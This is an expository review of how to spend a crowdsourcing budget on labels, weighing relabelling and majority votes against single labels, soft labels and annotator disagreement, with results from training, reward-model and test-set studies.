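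Simulations supported the calculation. With 500 labels, 50 features per item and p = 0.75, logistic regression and another fairly rigid method did best with one label per item. Relabelling worked better for decision trees, collections of trees and a method that labels each item according to the most similar known items. It also became more useful as Lin and colleagues let the decision trees grow deeper.

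As with label quality, majority voting helped most at intermediate values of labeller accuracy, p. For decision trees, votes of five and seven labels helped most when p was 0.65, and votes of three when p was between 0.65 and 0.75. Relabelling was pointless when labellers were very accurate. When they were close to guessing, a few votes improved the labels too little to make up for labelling fewer items.

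Single labels did better than relabelling when the budget was large. Lin and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a requester with unlimited money would label every item many times. In their tests with decision trees, relabelling did better at small budgets, but single labels overtook it at about 60,000 labels when p was 0.75 and at about 4,000 when p was 0.55. With enough examples, a tree of limited depth can no longer fit individual wrong labels and starts to average over them, as the formula assumes.

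The choice of learner can matter more than the labelling plan. When Lin and colleagues trained decision trees on the same 12 datasets, relabelling nearly always beat labelling more items, but the trees were less accurate than logistic regression, so a requester who could use either would have done better to switch to logistic regression.

### Large neural models

Most current systems for text take a large neural network already trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples for one task. These networks are very flexible, which should favour relabelling by Lin's argument, but they also start with much of the knowledge that a decision tree has to learn from the labels.

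Early evidence on fine-tuning favoured single labels. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested language models of several sizes and concluded that buying several labels for every example left too little data to train on. They recommend giving each example one label and spending the rest of the budget on relabelling the training examples the model gets wrong. This matched or beat the alternatives they tried, and it resembles Sheng's idea of using a trained program to find doubtful labels.

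Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, used real labellers instead of simulated ones. Nine or ten people, hired on Upwork, each labelled 3,000 news articles, 3,000 financial complaints and 3,000 film plots. Their average accuracy was 74% on the articles, 79% on the complaints and 56% on the plots, and more accurate labellers cost more. The team fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, and compared eight methods for deciding which texts to label next.

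Two methods that could send a text to several people tended to do better than two that picked the single best labeller for each text, though no method was best on all three datasets. On the news articles, further labels of any type barely changed accuracy after the 500 correctly labelled examples that every method started with. The study supports spreading repeat labels over different people instead of looking for the single best labeller, but it doesn't compare plain majority voting with single labels on the same budget.

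The Upwork data also show that relabelling cannot correct every error. All ten labellers were wrong on 89 of the 3,000 news articles. If labellers with the same average accuracy had erred independently, the expected number of such articles would be below 0.01.

A cheaper way to relabel is to ask the same person again. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) describes a method that sends labels that look wrong back to the original labeller, because a majority vote would strain a small budget. This can correct careless mistakes, but a labeller who has misunderstood the instructions will probably repeat the error.

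A requester may also be able to buy better labels instead of more votes. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced good labels at $1 each and weak labels, produced by a small language model, at $0.10 each. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no language tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less. With $256 to $512, the best plan was many weak labels followed by some good ones, and from about $1,000 it was best to buy only good labels.

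So better labels became the better use of the budget as it grew, the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found. This is probably because the two studies had different kinds of labelling error. Lin's labellers erred at random, so their mistakes averaged out over many items. A small model repeats the same kind of mistake, and a larger model trained on its labels will eventually learn it. Labelling more items therefore helps with random errors, but systematic errors call for better labels.

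Larger models also need fewer examples. On a broad knowledge test, 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they did bring out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples. When a model needs only a few dozen examples, a requester can easily check each one carefully.

### Preference data

Reward models learn from labels that mark which of two answers is better, and a language model can produce another pair of answers for very little money. Most of the cost is paying for the time a person needs to read both answers, and each new labeller has to read them again. The cost ratio u is therefore low, so by the formula it should be better to label more pairs once each.

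Chatbot preference data typically has one label per comparison. To imitate this, *ResponseRank* trained on one randomly chosen label for each of 9,846 comparisons from MultiPref, although four were available. For testing, it used the majority vote. It discarded ties, which were about a quarter of the labels, so many comparisons provided no training data.

More pairs help only if their labels carry the right information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small, carefully labelled starting set gave almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved the reward model steadily. By the formula, 12 million labels that were right only 55% of the time would still be worth 120,000 clean ones if the errors were random. Since the model still improved with curated pairs, the errors in the uncurated ones were probably systematic, or the pairs were unlike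 those in the tests. Repeated votes from the same sources wouldn't have fixed either problem.

In the same project, fewer than 20 trained labellers produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at 10 to 70 cents each, and a single comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. At these prices, 3,000 labels cost between 300 and 2,100 dollars.

A labeller can also give more information about each prompt by picking the best of several answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends choosing from more answers when human labels are scarce, because each resulting comparison is higher quality. When language models judge the answers and labels are cheap, it recommends choosing from fewer answers and collecting more comparisons.

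Related experiments also favour labelling more items. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compares ways to divide a fixed number of labels when training a search system, from one relevant passage for every query to four for a quarter of the queries. The system ranked the best results higher when the labels covered more queries. The extra labels for each query were on different passages, so the experiments didn't test voting, though they involved the same choice between adding labels to each item and labelling more items.

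Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how much a repeat vote adds in three collections of dialogue where three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. They hid one person's label and predicted it from none, one or both of the others. Knowing one vote raised the predicted probability of the hidden label by about 79%, 78% and 20% on average in the three collections, and knowing the other as well raised it by a further 25%, 20% and 7%. They also tested rules that give some utterances more votes than others. These rules beat an equal number of votes for every utterance in the first two collections, where the benefit of another vote was predictable, but not in the third.

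The gain from the extra vote was smallest for the emotions that were hardest to predict from other people's labels. A small gain from repeat votes can therefore mean that one label is enough, or that the labels contain little shared information. These results are about predicting what people will say, and the gain may differ for a program trained on the labels.

### Test sets

The usual advice is that test labels must be as clean as possible, even if training labels are not. Lin and colleagues assume this, and dataset builders commonly buy more labels per item for testing than for training.

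Labelling each item again is better when the requester wants to measure how accurate a program is. Suppose a program is right on 95% of items and the test labels are right on 90%, with unrelated errors. The program agrees with the labels 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time, so its measured accuracy is nine points too low. Taking a majority vote of three such labellers raises the measured accuracy to 92.5%, while adding more items with one label each only makes the estimate of 86% more precise. A requester who knows the accuracy of the labels from gold items can correct the measured accuracy, but only if the program and the labellers don't tend to fail on the same items.

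Often the requester only wants to know which of two programs is better. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that the best way to find out is to buy one label per item for as many items as possible. They consider two programs that give yes-or-no answers and whose accuracies differ by ε. The requester scores both on a test set and picks the one with the higher score.

Only the items on which the programs disagree affect the result. On each of them, a correct label gives a point to the program that is right, and a wrong label gives it to the other. On average, the better program therefore leads by (2q − 1)ε per item, where q is the accuracy of the test labels. Taking a majority vote of three labels per item raises this lead by a factor of 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items raises the ratio of the lead to its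 random variation by a factor of √3, about 1.73, so labelling more items always helps more.

For example, suppose one program is 82% accurate and the other 80%, their errors are independent, and the requester has 3,000 labels, each correct with probability p = 0.7. By a normal approximation, with ties broken by a coin toss, the test picks the better program 78.5% of the time if 3,000 items are labelled once each. With majority voting, this falls to 74.1% for 1,000 items labelled three times each and 72.4% for 600 items labelled five times each.

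The argument with √3 compares upper limits on the chance of picking the wrong program, and such a limit can be far above the true chance for one plan and close to it for the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore used Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which this chance shrinks as the test set grows, so their proof covers sufficiently large budgets. For small budgets, they calculated the exact probabilities for more than four billion combinations of settings, and labelling each item once always gave the lower chance of picking the wrong program.

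The same method shows how many programs can be compared on a test set. With 1,500 single labels that are right 75% of the time, a requester can be 95% sure of finding the best of 17 programs if the best one is 85% accurate and the others are at most 75% accurate. The cruder standard bound can't guarantee this even for two programs.

Buying a third label only when the first two disagree reduces the advantage of labelling each item once. By the comparison above, labelling each item once is still better at every p, but the difference is only about 10% of the budget when labellers are close to guessing. Dorner and Hardt leave such adaptive plans, and questions with more than two answers, as open problems.

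They also list exceptions, including expensive items. The same break-even costs apply approximately here, because comparing programs depends on (2q − 1)² just as training does. Medical scans and specially written exam questions may well be expensive enough to justify several votes per item.

A more serious exception occurs when wrong labels favour the worse program, for example because it learned the same crowd's mistakes. Suppose only the better program is right on 6% of items, where labels are right 60% of the time, and only the worse program is right on 4%, where labels are right 90% of the time. With single labels, the worse program leads by two points on average, and a larger test set makes it more likely to win. Voting can reverse this by bringing both label accuracies closer to 1, but in this example it takes more than 20 labels per item. If labels are right less than half the time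 on the items that only the better program gets right, voting makes the problem worse.

Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend first buying several labels per item for a small pilot sample, and using the disagreements to improve the instructions and choose suitable labellers. They recommend then buying one label per item for a large test set.

Their theorem also assumes that each item has a correct answer. Tests of whether a chatbot's replies are offensive or unsafe may instead aim to measure how a whole population would react, and one opinion per item is a poor guide to that. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number of labellers per item was 40 for chatbot conversations rated for safety and 9 for a toxicity dataset. These numbers rose to 100 and 20 when the analysis accounted for some labellers being consistently strict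 or lenient. Such habits don't cancel out when the same few people label more items, so the requester has to recruit more people.

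## Should the votes be merged into one label at all?

If a dataset stores only the winning labels, a program trained on them treats a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote as equally certain. At p = 0.7, the winning label is right with probability 0.70 after a 3–2 vote and 0.986 after a 5–0 vote. The requester has already paid for every vote, so keeping them costs almost nothing.

### How the votes enter training

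Most classification programs output a probability. Let s be the probability that a program gives to "abusive" for one comment. Training adjusts the program to reduce a penalty, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is −log s if the label is "abusive" and −log(1 − s) if it is "not abusive". The penalty is small when the program gives the recorded label a high probability.

Suppose five labellers vote 3–2 for "abusive". The table shows four ways to use their votes.

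| Method | What the program trains on | Loss | Value of s with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | One example labelled "abusive" | −log s | 1 |
| Separate votes | Five copies of the comment, one per vote | (−3 log s − 2 log(1 − s)) / 5 | 0.6 |
| Weighted copies | An "abusive" copy with weight 0.6 and a "not abusive" copy with weight 0.4 | −0.6 log s − 0.4 log(1 − s) | 0.6 |
| Soft label | One example with the target "60% abusive" | −0.6 log s − 0.4 log(1 − s) | 0.6 |

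The last three losses are equal, so the choice among them is mostly a matter of convenience. Sheng and colleagues proposed weighted copies in 2008 because existing software didn't accept soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one of the votes at random on each pass through the data gives the same loss on average. When they trained image classifiers on all the votes in CIFAR-10H, random draws and soft labels worked equally well. With only five or ten votes per image, random draws matched the full crowd's opinions slightly better, but this result rests on five training runs per setting.

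If the comment has a correct label, the vote share (0.6 for a 3–2 vote) is not the probability that the majority label is right (0.70 at p = 0.7). A program trained on vote shares learns to predict what a labeller would answer. To teach it what is probably true, the requester can use probabilities from the margin formula or the Dawid–Skene method as soft labels, if their assumptions hold.

### Why majority labels inflate confidence

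*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022; revised October 2026) compares training on all the votes with training on majority labels. In its basic model, each item has a score, which is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller answers "yes". Labellers therefore nearly always agree on items with extreme scores and split evenly on items with a score of zero. The correct label is the one that most labellers favour, which rules out misleading items. The program being trained is a logistic regression, which estimates each item's score from its features.

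With enough items, a program trained on all the votes recovers the true scores, which are log-odds. If 60% of labellers would call a comment abusive, it outputs 60%. A program trained on majority labels instead learns roughly how often a majority of n labellers would say "abusive", which is more extreme. Near one half, the slope of majority accuracy grows as √n, and Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimated scores grow in the same proportion. By their equations, the scores are about 0.9√n times too large when the features follow a normal distribution and n is large. For the 60% comment, the program outputs about 86% with 25 labellers and 97.5% with 100.

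The 86% figure is a reasonable forecast of the vote, since 25 such labellers produce an "abusive" majority 85% of the time. It is misleading only if the user reads it as the share of people who would agree. Cheng and colleagues also show that nobody can recover that share from the merged labels without knowing how many people voted and how their accuracy varies with the score. Requesters who publish only the merged labels lose this information permanently, whereas they can still merge the votes later if they keep them.

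### When merging is the safer choice

Merging the votes also slows down learning. Items on which labellers are evenly split are the most useful for locating the boundary between the two labels. After a majority vote of n labellers, the result is in doubt only for items within about 1/√n of the boundary, so fewer items are informative. As a result, the variance of the estimated boundary falls in proportion to 1/√n with majority labels, but 1/n when the program uses every vote. With 100 labels per item, merging makes the variance about ten times larger.

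This advantage depends on the program having the right model of how labellers answer. Suppose a tenth of all answers are careless clicks. Even the most blatant abuse then gets only about 95% "abusive" votes, but logistic regression predicts nearly 100%. Cheng and colleagues prove that, when the model is wrong in this way, adding votes to the same items eventually stops reducing the variance. Majority labels keep improving at their slower rate, because a few careless clicks rarely change the result of a vote on an obvious item. Merging is therefore more robust when a requester can't model the labellers well. Cheng and colleagues also describe how to keep the faster rate by first estimating each labeller's reliability and then training on all the votes.

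They tested these predictions on three sets of images. For the *Bluebirds* photographs, which show two similar species, they fitted logistic regressions with 1 to 35 labels per photograph. Using all the votes gave lower classification error and better confidence estimates than using majority labels. However, they measured error and confidence against the labellers' own answers, and the majority is often wrong, so the test shows which model better predicts those answers.

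On CIFAR-10H, the two methods performed almost equally well over the full set, where all the labellers agreed on more than 80% of the images. Using every vote worked better on the 441 images with at most 90% agreement. In the third test, a neural network supplied artificial labels whose accuracy the researchers could adjust. Training on every vote worked better than using majority labels, Dawid–Skene or another method that also estimates each item's difficulty. This was the most favourable case for keeping the votes, because the program had exactly the right model of the labellers.

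### High error rates and few labellers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, conclude that separate labels are generally preferable when labellers make many mistakes or when each item has few labels. They assume that labellers err at the same rate on every item with the same true label, so a split vote is due to chance and not to the item being close to a boundary. Merging removes wrong labels, but separate votes give the program more data to learn from. With many fairly accurate labellers, merging removes nearly all the errors and is the better choice.

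This appears to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who find that keeping the votes helps less on noisier problems, but the two papers mean different things by noise. Wei and colleagues mean a high error rate on all items, while Cheng and colleagues mean a large share of items on which labellers are nearly evenly split.

The proof by Wei and colleagues compares upper limits on the error, and the method with the lower limit may not have the lower error. In their formula, separate labels can have the lower limit only if merging reduces the share of wrong labels by less than √(ln(1/δ)/2N), where N is the number of items and δ is the chance that the limit fails. With 50,000 items and δ = 0.05, this is about half a percentage point. Merging three labels that are each right 82% of the time removes about nine points, so merging has the lower limit for most large datasets.

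The experiments support the rule of thumb better than the proof does. On CIFAR-10 images with simulated mistakes, separate labels did better at high error rates or with few labels, and merged labels did better otherwise. Sheng and colleagues had found a similar pattern with decision trees. Weighted copies were usually better than majority labels and never worse at p = 0.6, but had no advantage at p = 0.8.

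The evidence from real labellers is weaker. On CIFAR-10N, which has three labels per image and about 18% wrong labels, separate labels gave 89.77% accuracy and majority labels 89.52%. Wei and colleagues count this as a win for separate labels, but their own test gives a p-value of 0.708, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR-10H, where labellers made fewer mistakes, merging was reliably better. With 49 labels per image, merged labels gave 81.7% accuracy and separate labels 80.8%.

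Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found the reverse on CIFAR-10H, with 86.9% accuracy for soft labels and 85.7% for majority labels. Their networks and training methods differed, and a gap of about one point in either direction doesn't settle which approach is more accurate. The effect on confidence was much larger, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.9 percentage points for soft labels and 7.0 for majority labels.

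### How many votes a soft label needs

The number of votes worth keeping depends on what the requester wants the trained model to do. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, using 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, a textual-implication dataset with 100 human labels per item. Kohli drew 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 of the votes for each training item, turned them into soft labels and fine-tuned a language model on them. The experiment used five training runs, each with five random draws of the votes.

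Kohli scored the models on new items in two main ways. The first was KL divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the vote shares. If a share h of people chose a label and the model gave it probability s, the divergence is the sum of h · log(h/s) over the labels, which is zero for a perfect match. The second was the correlation between the entropy of the model's probabilities and the entropy of the votes, which is high when the model tends to be more uncertain about items that divided people more.

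In the table, 0% is the score of a model trained on majority labels and 100% is the score of a model trained on all 100 votes.

| Votes per item | Improvement in matching the vote shares | Improvement in identifying divisive items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Ten votes are therefore nearly enough to match the shares, but identifying the divisive items takes 20 to 50. KL divergence depends mainly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which a sample of three or five votes often misses. The pattern was similar in 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe, where three votes gave 90% of the improvement on the KL measure and 62% on the entropy measure.

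Kohli also tried label smoothing, which needs no extra labels and moves the same fraction of every majority label onto the other labels. It improved the match with the vote shares, but the correlation with human disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every setting, about the same as with majority labels. Soft labels from 100 people raised it to 0.64. Smoothing makes the model less confident about everything, because it carries no information about which items are doubtful.

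Soft labels, which keep the split of votes, helped little in predicting the most popular label. Accuracy was 77.8% with soft labels and 76.9% with majority labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Majority labels looked better on a standard test of confidence because that test counts the majority label as the truth. A model that gives 62% to a label chosen by 62% of people is therefore scored as underconfident.

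Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the study doesn't show whether ten votes each on 2,000 items are better than one vote each on 20,000. A program trained on single votes for many similar items also learns the vote shares, because the average loss over those votes equals the loss on a soft label.

### When no label is the correct one

In the cases covered so far, a dissenting vote was usually a mistake. But if readers simply differ over whether a joke is offensive, no answer is correct, so p and q are undefined.

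When no single answer is correct, the binomial formula gives the probability that a group's majority matches the majority opinion in the population. Suppose 60% of readers find a joke offensive. A random group of five labellers will produce an "offensive" majority 68% of the time, and a group of 101 will do so 98% of the time. The larger group makes the winning label more repeatable but no more correct, and merging the votes discards the opinion of the other 40% in both cases. A larger group does give a better estimate of the share of readers who find the joke offensive, with a standard error of 5 percentage points for 100 labellers, compared with 22 for five. Weighting the labellers with methods such as Dawid–Skene doesn't help preserve the minority opinion, because these methods assume one true answer and so treat people who often disagree with the rest as unreliable.

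Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that classifiers for such tasks should learn the vote shares. They trained classifiers on textual implication, the politeness of messages and ambiguous images. Training on these soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the human votes by 32% on average, and the classifiers' uncertainty followed human disagreement more closely.

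Soft labels can also help a program learn the majority's answer. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collected new human labels for images, some of them ambiguous, and measured separately the benefits of correcting wrong majority labels and of keeping the vote shares. On the ambiguous images, keeping the vote shares added a further 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy.

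Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, found an even larger difference on posts from the social network Gab, about 9% of which the majority called hate speech. BERT scored a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 47.8 when trained on majority labels and 71.0 when trained on soft labels. Calling every post harmless would also score 47.8, so the model trained on majority labels had learned almost nothing about hate speech.

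The main objection to keeping the votes separate is that many users need one decision. A moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, and knowing that 40% of readers would object doesn't settle which. If the decision follows the majority, keeping the votes may bring no benefit. In the politeness experiment by Singh and colleagues, accuracy was 51.98% with soft labels and 52.00% with majority labels. Muscato and colleagues found that RoBERTa, another language model, detected irony more accurately with majority labels (79.1%) than with soft labels (74.4%), although soft labels gave the better macro-F1.

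A requester who needs one decision doesn't have to merge the votes before training. Majority labels fix the threshold at one half in advance. If a children's website wants to hide comments that at least 30% of readers find offensive, majority labels are unsuitable because they put comments that offend 40% of readers in the same class as those that offend nobody. A program trained on vote shares lets the website choose the threshold and change it later. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also delays the merging. It groups labellers who tend to agree with one another, trains a program to predict each group's answer, and combines the answers only at the end. This did better than training on majority labels across several subjective language tasks.

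Choosing a threshold means deciding how much a minority's objection should count. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats labelling as a problem of social choice, the theory of how groups make collective decisions, with labellers as the voters. The result then depends on who votes, and balancing the labellers by age and gender may not make the result representative.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed more than 205,000 ratings of potentially harmful comments from four datasets. In two of them, no characteristic of the labellers, such as age or gender, had a clear effect on its own. The wording of the comment mattered more, and some effects appeared only in combination. In one of these datasets, the number of hateful words made little difference to younger labellers' ratings but affected older labellers' ratings more as age increased. A requester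 who wants to know how different groups would react therefore needs votes from each group on many kinds of comment.
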